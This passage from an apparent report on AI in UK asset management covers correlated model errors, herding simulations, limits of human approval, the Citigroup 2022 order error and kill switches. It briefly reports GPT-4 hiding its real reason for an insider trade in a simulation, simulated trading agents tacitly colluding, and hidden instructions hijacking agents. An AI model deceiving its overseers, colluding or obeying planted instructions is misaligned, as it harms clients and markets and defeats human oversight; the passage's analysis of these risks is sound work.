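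Past outages also hit firms that had kept much of their manual capacity. In 2015 BNY Mellon could have people price funds by hand because fund accountants still knew how, and because the calculation follows published prices and fixed rules. A firm that had since given this work to agents and redeployed the accountants would have fewer people to meet the same deadline. Working by hand would also be harder if the agents had made undocumented judgements, such as which records to trust.

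The longer an outage lasts, the more work piles up. In the earlier example, the backlog from a four-hour outage took 6.8 hours to clear. At the same rates, an outage lasting five eight-hour working days would leave a backlog of 13,600 tasks, which would take 68 hours, or more than eight working days, to clear. BNY Mellon's outage lasted about that long, while the AWS, OpenAI and Cloudflare outages all ended within a day.

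The objection is therefore convincing for research tools and other decision support, which is what most firms use AI for today. It is much weaker for a function with a daily deadline, such as fund valuation, if the provider is unavailable for a week and the people who used to do the work have left.

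## What happens when many firms rely on the same model's judgement

When many firms rely on the same model's judgement, they can make the same mistake or trade the same way. This is harder to notice than an outage because every system can still be running and no alarm sounds. Correlated errors are mistakes that different firms' systems tend to make at the same time or on the same inputs.

Suppose 40 asset managers use research assistants that run on one foundation model. A company publishes its annual report, and the model misreads a note about leases as a large new debt. Each assistant recommends selling 50,000 shares, and each manager agrees. Investors trade about 5 million of the company's shares a day, so one manager's order is 1% of a day's trading, but the 40 orders together are 40%. A common rule of thumb for the effect on the price is

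price move ≈ daily volatility × √(shares sold ÷ shares traded in a day)

If the share's daily volatility is 2%, one order moves the price by about 0.2% and all 40 move it by about 1.3%.

A supervisor at one of these firms sees a plausible recommendation, an order within every limit and an expected cost of 0.2%. She can't see the other 39 orders, because they are confidential. The 1.3% fall in price then seems to confirm that the model was right about the debt. As Aldridge and Krawciw point out, the true risk of a firm's strategy may depend on decisions at other firms that its own risk staff can't detect.

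### Why more firms don't cancel out a shared error

Markets normally absorb individual mistakes because many of them cancel out. If one manager overvalues a share and another undervalues it, their trades roughly offset each other.

Suppose each of n firms makes an error with variance σ², a measure of how large its errors typically are. Let ρ be the correlation between any two firms' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

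[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding firms shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². With 100 firms and a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.307σ², compared with 0.01σ² if the errors are independent. Going from 100 firms to 1,000 lowers it only to 0.3007σ².

Together, the n firms do as well as n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent firms would.

| Correlation | Variance of 100 firms' average error | What 100 firms are worth | Limit as firms are added |
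|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010σ² | 100 independent firms | None |
| 0.01 | 0.020σ² | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.109σ² | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.307σ² | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.505σ² | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | σ² | 1 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 halves the value of having 100 firms. It plays much the same role here as the share of common-cause faults did for backups.

### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

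If models from different companies made unrelated errors, firms could make their own errors less correlated by using different providers. Measurements so far suggest this helps less than hoped.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a public collection of tests. When two models from different companies both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The rate was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, and more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

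The same data give a rough idea of how well a second model works as a check. When at least one of two models from different companies was wrong, they gave the same answer about 24% of the time. If the two are equally accurate, the second gives a different answer about 66% of the time when the first is wrong. For two models from the same company, that figure is about 63%. A second model would therefore flag most errors, but it matters surprisingly little who made it. Somebody also has to work out which answer is right, which takes the skills that automation tends to erode.

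Agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gave 46 hard science questions to GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude family. All four models tested got six of them wrong, and GPT-4.1 and Claude were often confident when they chose the same wrong answer. Ding calls this part of the work exploratory, and one comparison, with only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

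In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task closer to investing than exam questions are. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied a share's price relative to its value, its recent momentum, its volatility and analysts' views. They compared the part of each model's trading that did not push the price back towards its value. This part was more alike in more capable pairs of models, even after allowing for whether both models had the same provider. Seven models make only 21 pairs, so the exact strength of this effect is uncertain. But if it holds, managers who each sensibly pick one of the best models will end up with models that make similar mistakes.

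Other studies have similar results. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites research in which eight models' stock-price predictions moved together, and a study where ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The formula above gives a correlation of roughly 0.68 for those ten forecasters. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study titled "Nine judges, two effective votes" on panels of AI judges.

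So a second provider can keep a firm running through the first one's outage, and it can catch a fair number of errors if the firm compares the two models' answers. It does much less to stop the market as a whole from making the same mistake. However, these studies did not test asset managers' tasks, where the models' errors could be more or less correlated. A manager could measure this by running both models on a few hundred documents that its staff have already checked.

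### Nagaraj and Lee's common-exposure result

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) extend this reasoning from average errors to extreme losses. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper's views are their own.

They model a "fleet" of AI agents that share a foundation model. Each agent can do a certain amount of harm, and controls can prevent or reverse some of it. In a bad state of the world, agents can do more harm and the controls work less well, for example because reviewers have too many alerts to handle. A faulty model update, or a hidden instruction that hijacks any agent that reads it, can put all the exposed agents into the bad state at once.

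They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. They prove that as the fleet grows, the risk specific to each agent averages out, but the common shock remains, so expected shortfall stays above the ordinary expected loss.

Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of failing in a given year, and a failure costs $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000 per agent. With 10,000 agents that fail independently, the worst 1% of years cost about $24,000 per agent. Now suppose half of the 2% comes from a faulty update that makes every agent fail at once. The expected loss is about the same, but the worst 1% of years cost $1 million per agent, no matter how many agents there are.

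The proof assumes that a shock hits all the exposed agents at once and that agents don't react to one another. Nagaraj and Lee later drop the second assumption and find that if agents copy each other more under stress, a shared risk appears even when every agent runs a different model and faces independent shocks. This is ordinary herding, and it limits how much a variety of providers can reduce shared risk.

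They also claim that monitoring and detection after the fact cannot remove the shared component, and that firms have to limit their dependence on any single model in advance. A monitor that prevented half the damage in the example would be well worth having, but the remaining worst-case loss of $500,000 per agent would not shrink as the fleet grew. Monitoring may also be weakest during a common shock, since every agent sets off alerts at the same time.

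Nagaraj and Lee state that all their numerical parameters are illustrative, and describe calibrating them to real data as the central open problem. Their theorem is convincing about the form of the risk, but it does not show whether a common shock is likely enough or large enough to worry an asset manager.

### The quant losses of August 2007

Firms can crowd into the same trades without sharing any technology. In August 2007, many hedge funds were using statistical models to rank shares, buying those at the top and selling short those at the bottom. Khandani and Lo (2007), as summarised by Aldridge and Krawciw, concluded that one or more large funds had been forced to shrink their positions quickly. Losses then spread to many similar funds that had no formal connection with them.

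The funds' own trades spread the losses. A fund that shrinks has to sell shares it owns and buy back shares it has sold short. Its selling pushes prices down and its buying pushes prices up, so any fund with similar positions loses on both. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of its investors' money, owns $4 billion of shares and has sold another $4 billion short. If the shares it owns fall by 1% and the others rise by 1%, it loses $80 million, or 8% of its investors' money. That may force it to shrink too, and its trades then cause losses at other funds with similar positions.

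A broad share index might barely move during this, because the buying and selling would partly offset each other. Each fund's system could be working as designed, and the fund's risk staff could know every position it held without knowing how many other funds held the same ones.

Crowding of this kind still happens. According to the Bank of England, many hedge funds use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in government bonds, and their selling contributed to a recent rise in French bond yields. The effects on other markets were limited.

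These cases weaken the argument that AI providers create the problem, since people with similar training, data and incentives can make similar trades. They also show how quickly similar positions lose money once somebody has to sell.

### Two simulations of AI crowding

Aldridge and Krawciw simulated crowding between two trading agents in calm and stressed markets. The risk of a joint drawdown, in which both agents suffer a large fall from their previous peak, rose from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% in stressed ones. An investor who had split money between the two for safety would lose much of the benefit just when it was needed. The data are entirely synthetic, so the figures reflect the assumptions in the code. They illustrate how a firm could calculate crowding risk and are not a forecast for real funds.

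Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, built a larger simulation of AI agents managing the portfolios of individual clients. Each agent forms views on 20 large US stocks, chooses an allocation, checks its risk and trades. Half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve them after a 15% loss. The agents' combined orders move prices, which can trigger further cuts.

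Kohli used stock returns from 1990 to 2022 and took the correlation between different providers' models, 0.48, from Ross and colleagues. He based the providers' market shares on chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. He also assumed that 40% of the variation in an agent's views comes from its client's own circumstances. With these settings, the views of any number of agents are equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors. Perfectly diverse providers would raise this only to 3.5.

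The main outcome is how far the agents push the whole market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The fall is 0.62% if agents hold 1% of the market, 1.41% if they hold 5% and 2.16% if they hold 15%. These falls are 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with conventional automated advisers that hold the same views but review each client once a month, with different clients reviewed on different days.

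Surprisingly, provider concentration made almost no difference to this measure. An agent that rates a stock poorly usually sells it and buys another, so shared views mostly move money between stocks. The whole market falls when risk rules make many agents sell everything at once. Kohli tested several remedies with agents holding 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on market-wide selling |
|---|---|
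| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | Up to 12% more |
| Large trades spread over five days | 24% less |
| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | 52% less |
| Limit on agents' trading once their combined volume is high | 27% to 59% less |
| Spread trades, varied settings and a trading limit together | 63% less |

The combined remedies had no measurable cost to clients. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents holding 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points without the remedies and by 2.5 points with them. They did not deepen the slower decline of 2008, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

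Concentration had a large effect in a different test, in which Kohli gave agents false information for five days. When it reached only the dominant provider, which served 80% of agents, the market fell by up to 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers. When it reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how many there were. Having several providers therefore protects against a fault in one company's model, but not against false information that reaches all of them.

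Nagaraj and Lee's advice to limit dependence on one model fits the first of these cases. It would do little to reduce simultaneous selling, and varying the risk rules seems far more useful for that. Kohli also writes that model diversity reduces crowding in individual stocks, but in his tests, having ten equal providers reduced it by at most 5%.

Kohli's results also bear on what regulators should measure. In 240 simulated economies, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the concentration measure described earlier, did not forecast market-wide selling. An index that combined the agents' total trading with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation. A regulator could calculate this index, though no single firm could, and Kohli describes a way to add up the trades without revealing any client's.

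These results all come from a model whose agents follow formulas instead of running on real language models, and it has no bargain hunters to buy when the agents sell too much. The model's clients are individuals, whereas an asset manager's funds have varied mandates and may not all sell together. Good data on trading by real AI agents don't exist yet, so the ranking of the remedies is more reliable than the percentages.

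### The Bank of England on interacting agents

In its November 2026 report, the Bank of England extends its concern about controlling AI agents to "multi-agent dynamics". According to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee looked at agents in different institutions that interact or respond to similar information. These agents could move deposits and investments faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent did what its owner intended.

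Suppose a bond fund keeps 5% of its assets in cash, and its investors normally withdraw at most 0.5% a day. The manager has at least ten days to sell bonds before the cash runs out. If the investors' AI agents all read the same bad news and withdraw 5% in one morning, the manager has to start selling that day, perhaps alongside other funds in the same position. The fund's staff have far less time than they planned for, even though none of its own systems have failed.

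Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said in June that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond in the same way to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, also warned of collusion (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Aldridge and Krawciw review supporting research by Dou and colleagues (2025), who found that simulated trading agents that learn by trial and error kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating or agreeing to do so. A compliance officer would therefore find nothing wrong in such an agent's instructions.

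The Bank of England is now running its own tests, which will focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In Project Logos, it is working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, to study AI agents that act as portfolio managers in simulated markets.

In simulations from European Central Bank research, some agents that learned by trial and error acted together in a way that resembled a bank run, whereas agents built on language models were less coordinated but more unpredictable (Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance*). In the variance formula, the language models may have had a lower ρ but a higher σ².

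### Firms' own data, human decisions and human herding

Asset managers add their own research, client mandates and instructions to the models they use, which should make their decisions less alike. Under Kohli's assumptions, raising the client-specific part of agents' views from 40% to 80% would make the agents equivalent to about six independent investors instead of two. In his simulation, this change reduced crowding in individual stocks by 10% to 15% and left clients better off. But market-wide selling rose by 6%, because the agents still had similar risk rules.

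Nobody knows how large the firm-specific part is at real asset managers. It may be smaller than the managers think, because many buy the same data and may write similar instructions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a stress test in which shared prompts led trading agents to concentrate on the same actions. Gong argues that the effect on markets depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how agents are distributed, connected and governed across institutions. If Gong is right, a firm's own data will help only when they change what its agent does as markets fall.

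People also still decide most trades, and few UK firms expect to let AI agents execute them within a year. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. This human control is a strong reason to doubt that AI agents could cause a crash today.

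It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI could make firms' decisions more alike, because people can pass on an error in the advice they read. Suppose 100 portfolio managers each combine an AI's valuation with their own. The AI's errors have a correlation of 0.5 between firms, the managers' own errors are independent, and both kinds are equally large. If w is the weight a manager gives to the AI, the correlation between two managers' final errors is

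0.5w² ÷ [w² + (1 − w)²]

When managers give the AI's judgement a weight of 20%, the correlation is 0.03 and the 100 managers are equivalent to about 26 independent ones. At 50%, the correlation is 0.25 and they are equivalent to about four. At 80%, they are equivalent to only two, although a person still makes every decision. The weight may well rise as managers come to trust the AI.

Assuming that managers' own errors are independent makes human judgement look better than it is, because human investors also herd, as August 2007 showed. A shared AI could still improve the market's judgement if it made each manager more accurate. Suppose that the correlation between 100 managers' errors is 0.1 without AI, and that AI halves the size of each manager's typical error. The average error would be smaller with AI as long as the new correlation stayed below about 0.43.

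The correlation of 0.48 that Kohli took from Ross and colleagues is slightly above that threshold. Kohli also cites Chen and colleagues (2024), who found a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' readings of market sentiment. They also found that language models extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasters did. Both correlations are between models, though, and firms' own data and staff would lower them. Whether AI makes the market's average judgement better or worse therefore depends on how much more accurate and how much more alike asset managers' decisions become with AI, neither of which anyone has measured.

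## Human approval of AI decisions and its limits

A person who must approve an AI system's decisions can refuse the bad ones, whether the mistake affects one firm or many. This works only if the person can tell a bad decision from a good one and is free to say no.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an AI agent proposes to sell 50,000 of a fund's shares in a bank because the bank's bad loans have doubled. A portfolio manager has to approve the sale.

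She needs enough time to open the bank's accounts and find the figure. She also needs information that doesn't come from the agent, because an agent that has misread the accounts will summarise them wrongly, and an agent may hide its real reason for a trade, as GPT-4 usually did in the insider-trading simulation described earlier. Independent information may be hardest to get for systems bought from outside providers. DIGIT reports that 34% of respondents to the 2026 UK survey named limited transparency as a major constraint on using outside AI.

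The portfolio manager has to be competent enough to know, for example, that a change in accounting rules can raise the bad-loan figure without any new losses. She also needs the authority to refuse the sale without first persuading her boss.

Finally, the person who approves the AI's decisions must not be penalized for refusing. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a sale the AI proposes is a mistake that would cost the fund $200,000, and checking would cost $5,000 through the delay. The expected loss from approving at once is $20,000, so she should check. But if her boss questions every delay and rarely traces a loss back to an approval, she is personally better off approving.

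If any of these conditions is missing, approval may add little. An expert with plenty of time can still approve a bad sale if she sees only the agent's summary.

### A reviewer's day

Time usually runs out first. Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for approvals. A full check of an order takes six minutes and catches 90% of errors, while a 15-second glance catches 10%. One order in 100 is wrong. She gives every order at least a glance and spends the remaining time on full checks. In minutes,

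full checks = (360 − 0.25 × orders) ÷ 5.75

up to the number of orders. The table shows what happens as the agent sends her more of them. The last two columns cover a month of 20 working days.

| Orders a day | Full checks a day | Glances a day | Wrong orders a month | Wrong orders approved a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| 120 | 57 | 63 | 24 | 12 |
| 600 | 37 | 563 | 120 | 102 |
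| 1,200 | 10 | 1,190 | 240 | 214 |

When one reviewer's workload doubles from 60 to 120 orders, the number of wrong orders she approves rises about tenfold. At 600 orders, she catches only 15% of the errors. The firm would need ten reviewers to check all 600 properly.

A more accurate agent helps less than one might expect. If the agent sends ten times as many orders but is wrong only a tenth as often, the reviewer approves about ten wrong orders a month instead of one. The error rate per order is slightly lower, so the firm may still consider the change worthwhile. But the improvement comes from the agent's accuracy, since the reviewer now catches a much smaller share of its errors. These figures also assume that the reviewer stays alert all day, although people tend to trust a system more the longer it works well.

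The firm's records would not reveal the problem, since every order has an approval next to it. A manager could test for it by planting a few wrong orders each week, blocked from reaching the market, and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

Volumes can also grow this way outside trading. According to DIGIT, 16% of firms that completed the full UK survey used agents for automated customer communications, and 34% either used them for this or planned to. A person who could approve every letter to 50 pension funds could not approve every message to 50,000 savers.

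### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

At Citigroup's London brokerage, a trader dismissed hundreds of warnings about a mistaken order and sent it to the market. The order did not come from an AI system, but the case involved human approval, alerts and several monitoring teams, and it is well documented in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms.

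The trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the field for the number of index units. The order system then created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended value.

At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up window listed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss without reading, and this trader dismissed them all. A second window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

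It was a public holiday in the UK, and the team that normally watched such orders had staff on leave. It had handed its work to another desk at 8:48, and that desk did not escalate 284 alerts about the basket. Another monitoring team used a system that filtered out almost all the alerts. That team emailed the desk at 9:31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

By then the trader had noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, at 9:10. In the 14 minutes before that, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup's staff checked newswires to find out why prices were moving. The firm lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling.

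The table shows what happened to the $444 billion.

| What happened | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped it | $248 billion |
| The trading system blocked it on arrival | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended it during execution | $163 billion |
| The trader cancelled it before it was sold or suspended | about $25 billion |
| Citigroup sold it | $1.4 billion |

Automatic limits stopped 94% of the total, and the warnings that depended on the trader's judgement stopped none of it. The trader did end the incident by cancelling the orders, but had time to do so only because the execution algorithm was spreading the sales over the rest of the day. Less than 1% of the orders sent to the algorithm had been filled by then.

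Both regulators criticised the lack of a hard block on a basket's total value, which Citigroup's New York desk had used since 2013. London had a limit of $2 billion on each stock, but the $444 billion basket was divided among 349 stocks, an average of $1.27 billion each, so an average-sized order passed. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million, which would have stopped an order of that size.

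The case is an imperfect test of human approval, because the trader who entered the order also confirmed it. A second person might have been more suspicious. But two other teams received alerts and neither warned the trader, so adding people does not necessarily help.

An asset manager whose agents draft orders could easily end up with similar windows. It could improve on them by making the reviewer type in the expected total before seeing the agent's figure, and blocking the order if the two differ widely. At Citigroup, the trader would presumably have typed $58 million. Alerts should also appear in order of size. The PRA describes an earlier incident at the same firm, in May 2018, when a monitoring tool did not rank alerts. Staff missed a rejected sell order until after the market's closing auction, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

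### Matching oversight to the decision

Since people can't properly check every AI decision, a common proposal is to choose the form of oversight for each kind of decision. The choice depends on the decision's materiality (how much harm an error could do), its reversibility (how easily the firm can undo it) and the system's autonomy (how much it does before a person is involved).

| Decision | Materiality | Reversibility | Suitable oversight |
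|---|---|---|---|
| Research summary | Low while an analyst reads it | Easy until somebody acts on it | Check a sample |
| Rebalancing order | High | Costly | Approve the whole order, with hard limits |
| Fund valuation | High | Difficult after publication | Independent checks, then approval before publication |

Suppose an agent writes 200 research summaries a week and 5% contain a serious error. An analyst who checks 20 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one bad summary that week, and a 98% chance within four weeks. The firm will soon learn that the agent has a problem, but some errors will still reach readers before they are caught. Sampling is not enough if a trading agent acts on the summaries without an analyst in between.

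Suppose a $1 billion fund has to rebalance by moving 2% of its assets from shares to bonds, and the agent proposes to sell parts of 100 shareholdings. Approving each sale separately would take a reviewer all day and could hide a mistake in the total. It is better for the reviewer to work out independently that the sales should total $20 million, then approve the whole order once. If the sale were a mistake, reversing it at half a cent per dollar would cost the fund $100,000. A hard limit slightly above $20 million would protect the fund from larger sales even if the reviewer approved the order too quickly.

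A fund valuation needs checking before investors trade on it. Suppose a $100 million fund was worth $10.00 a share yesterday and its benchmark index rose by 1% today. A simple program would estimate a price of about $10.10. If the agent calculates $10.16 and the firm allows a difference of five cents, the program holds the price until an accountant finds the reason. This check would not catch the 200 missing Nvidia shares from the earlier example, because at $200 each they are worth $40,000, or less than half a cent per fund share. Only a comparison with the broker's records would reveal them, so the accountant needs both checks before signing.

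This approach focuses human attention on the decisions where it helps most, but it has weaknesses. If orders below $250,000 need no approval, an agent can place 400 orders of $240,000 and trade $96 million without any approval. Citigroup's limit on single stocks failed similarly. Firms therefore also need limits on the running total. How easily a trade can be reversed also depends on what other firms do. Buying back shares costs much more if 40 managers made the same mistake and are all trying to buy at once.

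### AI that checks other AI

A second AI system could read all 600 orders and pass suspicious ones to the reviewer. In the tests described earlier, when one model was wrong, a model from a different company disagreed with it roughly two-thirds of the time. If the second system flagged two-thirds of the wrong orders and 3% of the correct ones, it would flag four of the six wrong orders and 18 correct ones on an average day. Fully checking these 22 would take the reviewer a little over two hours, leaving the rest of the day for other orders. She would catch between three and four wrong orders a day, compared with about one when she worked alone.

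The gain disappears if the second system makes nearly the same mistakes as the first. If it flagged only 10% of the wrong orders but still 3% of the correct ones, the reviewer would again catch about one wrong order a day. The firm might be worse off, because staff would believe two systems had approved each order.

Two systems that run on the same foundation model are especially likely to share a misunderstanding, and buying from different vendors does not guarantee different models. Systems that run on different models can still make the same mistake if both use the same false headline.

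A checker is more independent if it works from different evidence, such as the original filing or the broker's statement. It does not always have to be an AI. For example, the limit that could have stopped Citigroup's basket only requires comparing two numbers, which ordinary software does the same way every time.

One member cited in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) said that language models can offer traceability, and that tracking a model's reasoning could help people assess how decisions evolved. But a model's written reasons do not always reflect how it reached a decision, so a reviewer would still have to compare them with other evidence.

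### The debate over human in the loop

Many people who work with these systems doubt that human approval can keep up. In February 2026, members of the consortium, a forum for discussing AI in finance, said that human-in-the-loop oversight may come under increasing strain as firms adopt agents. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported similar warnings from the industry that month.

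*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop. In other words, someone at the firm should answer for the system's results whether or not a person approved each one.

There is a good case for making a senior manager accountable for an order system. That manager then has a reason to pay for hard limits, tests and monitoring, all of which work at volumes no reviewer could handle. A rule that merely requires approval can weaken that incentive, since a firm can comply by having a tired employee click "OK".

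AI services may also leave no obvious moment for approval. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, which is about retail finance, predicts a shift from occasional activity led by people to services that are "AI-enabled, continuous and delegated". A person can sign off on each quarterly rebalancing, but if an agent adjusts the portfolio every few minutes, the person would have to approve its rules and limits instead.

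However, accountability mostly works through incentives, and it doesn't stop a particular bad order. Citigroup was accountable for its trading systems in 2022. The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls, and the firm's own risk and compliance staff had identified weaknesses. The firm had fixed many of them, but the bad basket of orders still got through, and regulators fined the firm two years later.

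Others therefore want to keep human approval for consequential actions. Many firms already do this, including the large banks and hedge fund firms mentioned earlier that do not let AI decide trades by itself. News coverage of the Financial Stability Board's final guidance in October also described it as a call for more human oversight, five months after the board's officials expressed their doubts.

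These positions conflict less than they seem to. An asset manager can hold a named executive accountable for all its AI systems and still require a second person to approve a $20 million sale. The positions conflict mainly over fast, frequent decisions, where waiting for a person removes much of the benefit of automation. The sceptics seem right that individual approval of these decisions will become a formality. For a few large decisions that are hard to reverse, approval is a small burden and can work well if the reviewer has the time and information to refuse.

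### What UK regulators expect

The FCA reaffirmed in June 2026 that it does not plan AI-specific rules, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. It applies existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and those that make senior managers personally responsible for their areas. In March it had told asset managers and similar firms that it expected clear governance and oversight of AI, and named their reliance on third parties as a source of concentration risk.

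Firms found it hard to see how general rules applied to new uses of AI, and a parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from the regulator's supervision, industry contacts and AI testing programmes. It covers consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a Latham & Watkins analysis republished by LawFuel. The law firm advises companies to compare each AI use with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. The guidance also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

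Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. In Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms. But Rundle (2026) argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. Both could be right, in which case executives would face tougher enforcement without clear guidance on how many approvals are enough.

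On 24 November the FCA followed up with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page setting out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy AI agents in financial services. Including technology providers makes sense because a reviewer at an asset manager can only check what the vendor's product shows.

Little of the debate has been specific to asset managers. The Bank of England (2026) held separate AI roundtables with UK-focused banks, global banks and insurers. The firms supported its principles-based approach because it left them room to innovate. None of these roundtables was for asset managers, whose reviewers deal with different decisions and deadlines.

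### Does Article 14 of the EU AI Act apply?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. Oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context, much like the approach described above.

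The article does not apply to portfolio management as such. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not choosing investments, placing orders or valuing funds. An asset manager could therefore face stricter oversight rules for AI used in hiring than for AI used in trading. Other EU laws, such as those on algorithmic trading and digital resilience, may still apply to trading.

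An asset manager could voluntarily adopt Article 14's list as a reasonable start. The article covers information, competence and the ability to refuse, but it does not set a minimum time per decision or protect reviewers from blame for delays.

### What firms have in place

More than nine in ten respondents to the UK regulators' 2026 survey use human sign-off, and DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Controls that work after a system goes live are much less common. About half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. Fewer than half have an incident playbook, a written plan for what to do when an AI system fails.

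The sign-off figure is of little use for judging the quality of human review. A firm would report human sign-off whether an expert spends an hour on each decision or someone clicks through 1,200 a day.

In the US, 24 of 75 large managers (32%) disclosed a formal AI governance policy in Form ADV, the document in which investment advisers describe their business to the SEC and their clients. Others may have a policy that they did not mention, so the true share could be higher. The gap between the UK's 94% and the US's 32% also does not establish a difference between the two countries, because UK firms were answering a direct question from their regulators.

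The UK figures suggest that many firms have put more effort into approving AI decisions than into noticing and handling the mistakes that get through. The reviewer in the earlier example, checking 600 orders a day, lets through about five mistakes daily.

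## Stopping a failing system and working without it

A firm whose reviewer misses five bad orders a day needs other ways to catch them. Automatic limits can block some bad orders, and a kill switch can interrupt others. But stopping the system leaves trades, payments and valuations unfinished, and people then have to complete them.

### Limits and kill switches

The simplest control checks each order before it reaches the market. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires several such checks from firms that trade by algorithm. Price collars block orders outside a set price range. Other limits cap an order's value, its volume and the number of messages a firm sends to an exchange. The regulation also requires a throttle that disables the system after a strategy has run a preset number of times, and a working one would probably have stopped Knight's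 router.

A loss limit applies to a strategy's total losses rather than to individual orders. Suppose a strategy's daily result has a standard deviation of $200,000. If results follow a normal distribution, a limit that halts the strategy after it loses $400,000 in a day would be triggered by bad luck almost six times a year, and staff might get used to restarting the strategy without checking for a fault. Raising the limit to $600,000 reduces false alarms to about one every three years, but a real fault would then lose 50% more money before the strategy is halted.

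The last resort is a kill switch, which cancels a firm's unexecuted orders but does not reverse trades already made. The European Commission requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of these orders immediately, at every trading venue they are connected to.

| Control | What triggers it | Who uses it | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order limit | An order above a set price, size or value | Automatic; risk staff set the limit | Decide whether the order was genuine |
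| Throttle | Too many repeats of one strategy | Automatic; a designated person switches the system back on | Find out why it repeated |
| Loss limit | A loss or position above a set size | Automatic; risk staff set the limit | Decide whether to keep, hedge or sell the position |
| Kill switch | A person's decision or an alarm | Trader, risk staff, broker or exchange | Establish what traded and manage what the fund now holds |

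EU firms must have a policy on using the kill switch, but the regulation doesn't specify who may press it. It requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. It makes sense to let either of them stop the system alone but to require both for a restart, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a late one. The European Commission also allows a firm to release an order blocked by its limits only in exceptional circumstances, after risk staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. By contrast, a trader at Citigroup was able to dismiss 646 warnings alone.

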